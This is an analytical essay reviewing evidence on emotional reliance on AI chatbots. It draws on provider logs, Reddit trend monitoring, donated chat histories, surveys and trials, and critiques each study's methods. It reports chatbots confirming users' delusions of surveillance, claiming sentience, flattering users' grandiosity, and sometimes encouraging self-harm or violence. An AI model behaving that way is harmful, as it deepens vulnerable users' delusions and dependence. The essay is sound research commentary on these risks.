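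Real figures differ in the same way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses chat histories that ChatGPT users donated to researchers. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion rose from about 40% after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. One companion-like exchange seems to have been enough for a participant to count, which may explain why these shares are so much higher than the 1.9% of messages. People who send more messages also have more chances to send one that qualifies, so part of the increase could reflect heavier use in general. People who donate their chats may not be typical users.

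| Source | What it counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Use of ChatGPT as a companion | Participants | Nearly 70% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | Conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional conversations | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
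| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and role-play | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| OpenAI | Signs of heightened attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Signs of heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |

People are usually the right denominator for measuring emotional reliance, because it is people who become reliant. Conversations and messages are still useful denominators for studying how a model behaves. For example, if a provider wants to know how often its model encourages someone to stay in and talk instead of seeing friends, it should count the model's replies.

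### Measuring possible harm

Counting emotional conversations doesn't show whether they harm anyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to assess harm more directly by looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

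Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes a model confirming a user's delusions, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly told users they were right that they were under surveillance. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe distortion potential and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

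Two of the scales come close to measuring emotional reliance. A "severe" rating on the attachment scale means that a user's identity is bound up with the AI, and on the dependency scale it means that a user can't get through the day without it. Severe ratings on each scale appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000 but were less common than severe vulnerability. Conversations rated higher on either scale also had more potential for distortion. This doesn't show that attachment causes the distortion, since a person in a crisis might be prone to both.

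The researchers rated conversations by their potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what users did next. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

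The validation of these ratings provides little evidence that the model can distinguish severe cases from moderate ones, and the 0.076% figure depends on that distinction. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which would have made the reported rates a little too low.

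Changes in who uses the product can also hide a problem. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate distortion potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40% of the total. If many more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even if people discussing their relationships were no safer. A provider should therefore track the rate for each kind of conversation as well as the overall rate.

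### Why high ratings aren't reassuring

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A user who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him may be grateful to be told firmly that they are. The people who rate conversations are not a random sample, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's experience with its flattering update, when ratings of single replies failed to reveal the problem.

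The ratings can do more damage if a company trains on them. In a separate test with invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more distortion potential. They note that users might truly want to defer to an AI in some of these cases. Even so, a provider that treats approval as evidence of safety would rank some of the conversations that most need attention among the safest.

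Anthropic's finding about mood has a similar weakness. In the 2025 study, users' language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of emotional conversations. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but acknowledged that it had not studied whether such conversations lead to dependency. If someone relies on a chatbot to calm down, we would expect them to sound calmer at the end, so the result is good news about individual conversations but doesn't rule out that people are becoming dependent.

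Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe ratings also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, so the new models are an obvious possible cause, but a different mix of people may have started pressing the feedback button, or users may have begun trusting Claude with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by rating a random sample of conversations from each month, if it still has them, and comparing people who used Claude before the release with those who joined later.

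### Dependence that builds over months

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining single conversations. A classifier can flag a message like "I can't cope without you", but most people who come to depend on a chatbot probably never say so that plainly. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty in its work on risks of self-harm and violence, where the signs may be spread across many messages and become clear only over time.

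Anthropic's 2025 study shows how easy it is to miss repeated use in a random sample. The sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in every emotional category. Anthropic rightly says this shows that heavy users didn't drive its results, but doesn't show that there are none.

OpenAI's study of voice users shows that a provider can follow people over time without anyone reading their chats. The system stored only the classifiers' labels, linked to internal user identifiers. For each person with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to those daily shares. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed emotional cues increasingly often. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in these people's lives caused the increase.

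This method could miss some of the clearest cases. If someone goes from one conversation a day to ten, all of them emotional, their line stays flat because the share is 100% throughout. The study also ran for only three months and selected power users on a day when they were using ChatGPT unusually heavily. Many of them would have used it less afterwards anyway, and if emotional cues are more common with heavy use, some of the falling lines may reflect that drop in use.

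A better method would be to follow a random group of new users for a year, recording how many days a month each person has an emotional conversation and what share of their total use is emotional. This would show a change like the widower's, but the provider would still have to ask some users about their lives outside the chatbot.

### What providers choose to publish

Outsiders see only the results that a company releases. The company chooses the definition, the denominator and the date, and it can stop publishing a measure if the results start to look bad. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing these studies voluntarily, especially as several of the findings are unflattering.

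OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools will change. Without a way to compare the old and new versions, outsiders could not tell whether a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% meant that fewer people were attached to ChatGPT or that OpenAI had adopted a stricter definition. OpenAI could solve this with little effort by running both versions on the same month of data and publishing both results.

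The published figures from all of these companies' studies of emotional use cover almost no minors, except those who lied about their age. OpenAI's voice study excluded people who said they were under 18, and Anthropic restricts Claude's website to adults.

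## Evidence gathered outside the company

Outsiders can study how people use an AI system without relying on what its provider publishes. They can read users' public posts, ask users to donate their chats, or survey the general population. A company can't suppress these results, but they come only from people who were willing to post, donate or answer.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened one day after ChatGPT itself. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts written there by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025. To find topics without choosing them in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to describe each post using four entries from a list of 128. A language model read examples for each entry and gave it a name. The researchers dropped 42 entries that were too generic,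 too rare, or about images or product releases, then had a language model check every post for the remaining 86 topics.

Seven topics formed an emotional group, because they tended to appear in the same posts or to rise and fall together.

| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Later share | Change in fitted trend | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | × 5.1 | Yes |
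| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | × 4.8 | Yes |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | × 3.0 | Yes |
| Naming ChatGPT | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025) | × 2.3 | Yes |
| Poetic language | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | × 3.2 | Only before correction |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | × 1.2 | No |
| Stories of positive impact | 2.8% | 3.1% (January 2025) | × 0.86 | No |

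With 86 topics and the usual 5% error rate, about four would seem to change by chance alone, so Dai and colleagues divided the permitted error rate by 86. The trend in "poetic language", a topic that consists mostly of long prose written by ChatGPT, was not significant at this stricter threshold. Posts about sentience and positive impact had no significant trend even at the 5% threshold.

The figure for attachment is somewhat inflated because the researchers measured the trend for late-peaking topics only up to the peak. Attachment posts peaked in April 2025, the month of the flattering update. Therapy posts were still at 3.0% when the data ended.

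The two topics also overlap little. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were about both. Excluding those, 6.6% of the attachment posts also complained that ChatGPT had recently got worse, compared with 1.0% of the therapy posts. People who write about attachment seem to mind changes to the model much more, so attachment posts are probably the better indicator of emotional reliance.

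Both topics began to rise around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. To estimate when the trends changed, Dai and colleagues let each trend line bend only on the dates of 12 major releases, and repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the posts. The line for therapy bent at GPT-4o's release in 79 of the resamples, and the line for attachment in 63. This is decent evidence that something changed in the spring of 2024, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o was the cause. OpenAI had released ChatGPT's memory feature two weeks earlier, on 29 April, and that date wasn't among the 12, so the method would have attributed any effect of memory to GPT-4o. A chatbot that remembers what a user said about his late wife could easily attract as much attachment as one with a warmer manner. Dai and colleagues don't make a formal claim about causes.

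More posts about a use don't necessarily mean more use. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% over the same three years, but people probably didn't stop using ChatGPT for programming. Dai and colleagues suggest that people post about things that are new or that stir strong feelings, and stop once a use becomes routine. The rise in therapy posts could therefore mean that more people were using ChatGPT for therapy, or that more of those who did thought it was worth posting about.

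### How PuLSE raises an alarm

These trends are easy to see in hindsight. Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), that uses only the posts available by a given day, and ran it on the old data to see when it would have raised an alarm.

PuLSE learns 64 topics from the forum's first 16 weeks of posts. As new posts arrive, it checks how well those topics describe them. If the error has clearly risen more than 5% above its starting level, PuLSE learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far. It did so in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

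An analyst then picks some topics to watch. For each one, PuLSE fixes a baseline *b*, the topic's average level up to that day, and compares two hypotheses about later posts:

no meaningful growth: the topic's share ≤ 1.05 × *b*

growth: the topic's share > 1.05 × *b*

PuLSE decides between them with an always-valid sequential test, which keeps its error limit however often someone looks. It works by the same kind of betting as the test for comparing groups of complainants. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and bets every day that the topic will exceed the bar:

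new total = old total × [1 + λ(*x* − 1.05*b*)]

Here *x* is the topic's share of that day's posts. The test sets the stake λ, between 0 and 1, using only data from earlier days, so nobody can adjust the bet after seeing the result. If the topic hasn't grown, the bets are fair at best, so the total doesn't tend to rise. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the alarm goes off at ten dollars, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% even if the betting continues for years.

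Suppose a topic's baseline is 2%, so the bar is 2.1%. A day on which 5% of posts are about the topic multiplies the total by at most 1.029. It would take 81 such days in a row to turn one dollar into ten, so a single viral thread can't set off the alarm.

An analyst who watches several topics has to split the 10% between them. With three topics, each total must reach 30 dollars, and with all 64, each total must reach 640 dollars.

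The threshold of 1.05 is low, so an alarm means only that a topic has probably grown by more than 5%. It does not show that the growth is large or will last, or that anyone has been harmed.

### The alarm of October 2024

One of the topics PuLSE learned in April 2024 was named "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". An analyst watching only that topic would have received an alarm on 20 October 2024. With three topics, the alarm would have come on 29 October, the date Dai and colleagues emphasise, and with all 64, in mid-December. They compare these dates with a timeline of what was publicly known.

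| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o includes a short section on emotional reliance |
| 25 October 2024 | The Washington Post covers the use of chatbots for therapy |
| 29 October 2024 | PuLSE would have raised its alarm |
| March 2025 | OpenAI publishes a four-week trial on the emotional effects of chatbots |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the flattering update |
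| May 2025 | Rolling Stone publishes the earliest report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai and colleagues know of |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company has tracked personal and mental-health use for about a year |

Dai and colleagues write that the alarm would have come months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged this impact, but their own timeline doesn't quite support that. OpenAI had named the risk in its system card more than two months before the alarm, describing users' language that might suggest they were forming a connection with the model, and a national newspaper had covered chatbot therapy four days before it. The alarm would have added evidence that this kind of use was growing on ChatGPT, which neither had shown. OpenAI might have gained little from the alarm because it was about to survey its users and follow its heaviest voice users anyway.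 A regulator or journalist without access to the logs would have gained much more.

The result also owes something to hindsight, because Dai and colleagues picked the therapy topic by hand, knowing what had happened. An analyst in April 2024 who didn't know which topic would matter could have watched all 64, and the alarm would still have come four months before the flattering update. But she would have had other alarms to check, since about a dozen topics outside the emotional group also rose significantly over the three years, including lost conversations and slow responses. Dai and colleagues report alarm dates for only a handful of topics, so it's unclear how many alarms she would have had to read before reaching this one, though the word "therapist" in the topic's name would have made it easier to notice.

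The result depends more heavily on when PuLSE learned its topics. The first set, from March 2023, already included a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never raised an alarm, even when the researchers tested it alone. They blame the topic, which probably captured later posts about therapy poorly. In the second set, from September 2023, the closest match was "medical and psychological advice". It would have raised an alarm between late November 2024 and mid-February 2025, depending on the start date and on whether the analyst watched one topic or three. Another topic in that set, "gratitude toward ChatGPT", would have raised one as early as 25 October, but few people would have taken gratitude as a warning. The good version of the topic existed only because PuLSE happened to update its list a few weeks before GPT-4o came out. Relearning the topics on a fixed schedule as well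 would be safer.

A live version would also have differed in smaller ways. GPT-4.1 mini, which named the topics, did not exist in October 2024, though an older model could probably have named them nearly as well. The researchers also left out deleted posts, some of which a live monitor would have collected before they were deleted.

Reddit's users are a further problem. They tend to be young, male, white and educated, so the 3% of posts about therapy can't be read as a share of ChatGPT's users. The trend is more reliable than the percentage, because the typical person in the data posted once and about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. A few enthusiasts can't have produced the growth. But the data would miss a use that spreads among people who don't post on Reddit, who probably include the widower who talks to a chatbot every night.

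### What people complained about when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a colder model than GPT-4o, and initially retired GPT-4o. This was a sudden withdrawal for people who relied on GPT-4o, and their reaction is some of the best public evidence of reliance.

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on the forum from 7 to 14 August. Of these, 1,332 expressed hatred of the new version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or complained of missing conversations. The therapy or attachment label also applied to 164 of these complaints. The researchers then looked for narrower themes within the complaints and found another 242 with an emotional element, such as grief over lost conversations, which brought the total to 406, or 30.5% of the complaints.

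OpenAI's own researchers had found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The two figures are compatible because this one is a share of all messages, while the other is a share of public complaints about losing something. Someone who asks for twenty spreadsheet formulas a day adds many messages to the total but has no loss to complain about if GPT-5 writes formulas equally well.

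The gap doesn't show how much more likely emotional users were to complain, because that depends on what share of users they were. They would have had to be more than 20 times as likely to complain as other users if they made up 2% of users, but only about four times as likely if they made up 10%. The 1.9% figure doesn't provide that share, because it is a percentage of messages, not users.

Dai and colleagues describe 30.5% as a minimum, but it could be too high. Of the 242 extra posts, 169 came from a theme that includes criticism of emotional limits on the models. That theme might include a novelist annoyed that GPT-5 wrote flat love scenes, even if the novelist didn't rely on the model emotionally. Counting only the 164 posts with a therapy or attachment label gives 12%. Even that is far more than the message count would suggest, which supports Dai and colleagues' argument that frequency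 of use is a poor guide to how much a use matters to people.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied how Character.AI users reacted on a Reddit forum when the service temporarily went down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes one outage during which people posted more than 30 times as often as in a normal hour. Many users described what they called symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness, and others mentioned lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

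An outage at a bank would also produce many angry posts, so the surge alone is weak evidence. The descriptions of withdrawal are more informative, but AISI doesn't count them, and some people may have been joking or exaggerating. A comparison with outages of a coding assistant would help show how much of the distress is specific to companionship.

### Donated conversations

Public posts contain only what people say about their chats, so researchers who want to see the chats themselves need users to share them. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to collect chat histories from 300 users without OpenAI's involvement. It also surveyed those users to compare what they said they used ChatGPT for with what they had typed.

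*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the most severe cases. It analysed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some donors answered a public appeal, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

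The researchers read samples of the logs, listed 28 behaviours and had a language model check every message for them. The model detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person.

Some behaviours were more common in long conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for a long time anyway may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

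The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. The logs included 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts 82 times, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of those cases. (Elsewhere the paper puts this at 17%, apparently by confusing it with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

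These percentages are less exact than they look. In a sample of 560 message checks, the model's label matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two of the researchers read all 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts and found that only 82 were flagged correctly.

The study can't show how common delusional spirals are, or what causes them. Moore and colleagues selected people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group. Chatbots might flatter unharmed users just as often. Like the early paper on seven boys with myocarditis, the study is useful mainly because it shows others what to look for. *DelusionEval* (2026), for example, turned transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into a test for newer chatbots, which still showed behaviours typical of the spirals.

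The largest donated collection of ordinary use discussed here is the 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that other researchers used to study health advice. Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed it in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's study. They paid 1,252 people on a crowd-work website to donate their complete histories, some going back to December 2022. A model labelled a conversation "expressing" if the user was mainly sharing emotions, statements or reflections. The share of such conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth in all four countries.

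Complete histories let researchers follow the same person over time, which is rarely possible with public posts. For 449 long-term users, the researchers compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and rose for 81% of users. The growth therefore can't be due only to more talkative people joining later. The result also suggests that the rise in emotional posts on Reddit at least partly reflects a change in use, and not only in what people thought worth posting.

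However, the classifier was poor at identifying expressive conversations. When one of the researchers labelled 194 by hand, only 35% of those the classifier had marked as expressive really were, although it had found 78% of the real cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78). False positives may also have become more common over time, because people who have learned to give ChatGPT more personal context will sound more expressive even when they want something practical.

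Most expressive conversations weren't signs of reliance either. One of the researchers read 400 of them and found that nearly all included a request rather than only expressing emotion. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell whether people had learned that giving background gets them better answers or whether newer models led them to share more. Either way, people were telling ChatGPT more about their lives, which could make reliance easier to develop.

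In India, 88.6% of conversations in which users asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Most of this difference comes from the topics people discuss, but an English-only monitor would still miss a larger share of emotional use than of practical use. Moore and colleagues excluded non-English logs, and r/ChatGPT is mostly in English.

Letting donors choose which chats to share adds another source of bias. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, and kept only 145 after removing those that were too short or were role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The Replika transcripts averaged 564 turns but had a median of 30, so a few very long conversations would dominate any count of messages. Asking for complete histories avoids selective sharing, but people with the most painful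 histories may still refuse to donate.

### Surveys of the population

Surveys can reach people who would never post or donate, and they cover every product at once, including companion apps whose makers publish nothing. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. At that sample size, the margin of error on the weekly figure is a little over one percentage point.

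The 8% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show heightened attachment. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort every Sunday would count in AISI's figure but may not be attached to it. The daily users are more likely to rely on a chatbot emotionally, but how often they talk to it doesn't show whether they could manage without it. Researchers could ask them that directly in a survey, along with whether they see their friends less than they did a year ago, which chat logs don't reliably record.

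American surveys that Moore and colleagues cite show how much the wording matters. In nationally representative samples of adults, 16% said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Among teenagers, one survey found that 13% used generative AI for emotional support, while another found that 52% regularly used AI for companionship. Both figures might be accurate, since a teenager who jokes with a chatbot character after school could say yes to companionship and no to emotional support. These surveys do at least include minors, whom the companies' published studies mostly leave out.

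Surveys also depend on memory and honesty. People may be embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot, and some probably don't think of it as emotional support when a conversation about a work problem turns into one about their marriage. Both problems would make the figures too low.

A survey has to be repeated to show a trend. In July 2026, Enock and Margetts reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* that people in the UK who use AI tools are increasingly turning to them for personal support, emotional advice and companionship. This matches the direction of change in the Reddit posts and the donated chats. These sources have different biases, so their agreement is better evidence of growth than any one of them alone.

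But surveys are a poor way to discover new uses, because someone has to think of the question first. AISI asked about companionship after it was in the news. An open question, such as "What did you last use a chatbot for?", could catch uses that nobody had listed. Even then, a new use that one person in a thousand had taken up would appear about twice among 2,028 answers, and an analyst would have little reason to notice it.

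## Experiments on whether emotional use causes harm

Provider logs, donated chats and surveys all suggest that emotional use is growing, but they can't show whether it makes people worse off. The widower, for example, was lonely before he began talking to Claude in the evenings. A study could correctly find that he was lonely and a heavy user without showing how the chatbot had affected him.

Following people over time gives only limited evidence about whether chatbot use causes loneliness. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and house moves to account for their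 effects. But questions about events wouldn't capture a slowly deepening depression, which could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with the chatbots had slightly lower wellbeing, and most of the difference was associated with spending less time with other people in person. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people may have lost touch with their friends first and then turned to a chatbot. The results fit both explanations equally well because the analysis used in-person contact only from the second survey, which also measured later wellbeing. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out by then.

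An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of use, so that lonely people are about equally common in every group.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known experiment is a four-week trial that MIT researchers ran with OpenAI as a companion to OpenAI's study of voice users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the participant chose). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

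The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. After a month, people who had personal conversations were not detectably lonelier or more dependent than people who had impersonal ones.

This result rules out large differences. If the nine groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode, which is enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or a smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. But participants used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

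The finding that worries people most is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The trial didn't randomise how much they chose to use it, so this is a correlation, like those in provider logs. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which removes part of the problem but not the effect of anything that went wrong during the month, such as a participant losing her job in the second week and then spending her evenings with ChatGPT.

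The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the beginning. The chatbot may have helped, but people may also have enjoyed taking part in a study, or some may have joined during an unusually bad week and would have felt better anyway. The effects reported in that version were small. The strongest effect involving conversation type was on how much people socialised, and it was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05.

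### Comparing a chatbot with something else

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. People who saw the chatbot as more human also said it had affected their relationships more, but the trial did not randomise how human it seemed, so the link may not be causal.

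UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports the most encouraging result, though a modest one, from a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Each day, the students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a bot designed to act as a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students had less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after journaling, but the bot did no more than the journal to reduce loneliness. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The researchers note that the trial doesn't show that chatbots cause harm, and that chatbots might be more valuable for isolated people than for students, who are surrounded by potential friends. The widower, for example, may not be able to find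 a stranger who will text him back every day.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested emotional use more directly. In this five-week study, the researchers asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing emotional or social matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group, relative to the second. However, one of the suggested activities was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some participants became attached partly because they did what the researchers asked. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, one about the AI they had been using and the other about AI in general. The first group also became more comfortable asking AI for help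 with stress and personal problems, which could be a benefit or the beginning of reliance.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, provides the comparison missing from the MIT trial. It randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

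These participants mostly weren't using ChatGPT for comfort, since 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Their written answers suggest the simple explanation that they asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the AI. If that is right, a provider that monitors only emotional conversations would miss one way its product makes people lonelier. For example, a man who asks the AI how to fix a boiler instead of asking his neighbour loses a conversation with his neighbour, but his chat log shows only a question about boiler repair.

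I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effect. The p-value is unremarkable, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have felt better because they expected a break from AI to be good for them.

 

### Warmth and flattery

Some experiments vary how the model behaves instead of what people use it for. The largest comes from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth, somewhat like a dose, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory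 of earlier chats. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants with a warm model also showed more attachment. They were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and was lower with the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

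Kirk and colleagues also counted people who showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less, meaning that their ratings of it fell while their sadness at the end of conversations rose. One more person fell into this category for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discussed emotional topics. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but the category doesn't measure harm. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so some of them may just have been sorry that it was ending.

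Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was zero, with a 95% interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which excludes all but very small average effects over a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had elsewhere. The comparison with the separate group wasn't randomised, and it's a little hard to believe that discussing politics with a chatbot improves emotional health.

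Flattery has clearer effects, at least in the short term. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

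"Dependence" in the title refers to that trust and willingness to return after a single conversation, so the experiments don't show that flattery causes emotional reliance. They also had no neutral group, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference could therefore come from the critical model making people more contrite. Still, damage to a friendship is a harm, and it could plausibly lead someone to rely on a chatbot for company. A warmer tone had no significant effect on people's judgements, so making a model sound less friendly would probably not fix this problem if the model still agreed with everyone.

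### What distress on withdrawal shows

Outages and sudden product changes are natural experiments because users don't choose when they happen. When Character.AI went down or OpenAI retired GPT-4o, people who relied on them lost access regardless of how they were already feeling. The timing was therefore close to random, so it is reasonable to conclude that losing access caused the distress that followed.

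Users' distress at losing a chatbot shows that they had come to depend on it, but doesn't prove that it had been harming them. People are also upset when a friend moves away or their choir disbands. Patients who suddenly stop taking an antidepressant can feel ill, and their doctors don't treat this as proof that the drug was bad for them. The distress is still a harm in itself, and the provider is partly responsible for it.

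Even evidence of dependence needs careful interpretation. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Those who did had reported much more sadness at the end of their conversations, so the gesture was probably more than politeness, but it is far from addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games in the Replika trial were more habit-forming than the companion.

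A better test of harm, used by drug reviewers, is whether the problem eases after a few days without the product and returns when use resumes. The trial by Zhao and colleagues meets only the first condition. Loneliness fell during the break, but two weeks after participants went back to AI, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group (β = −0.16). Perhaps they had kept asking other people for help, or perhaps AI was not the main cause of their loneliness.

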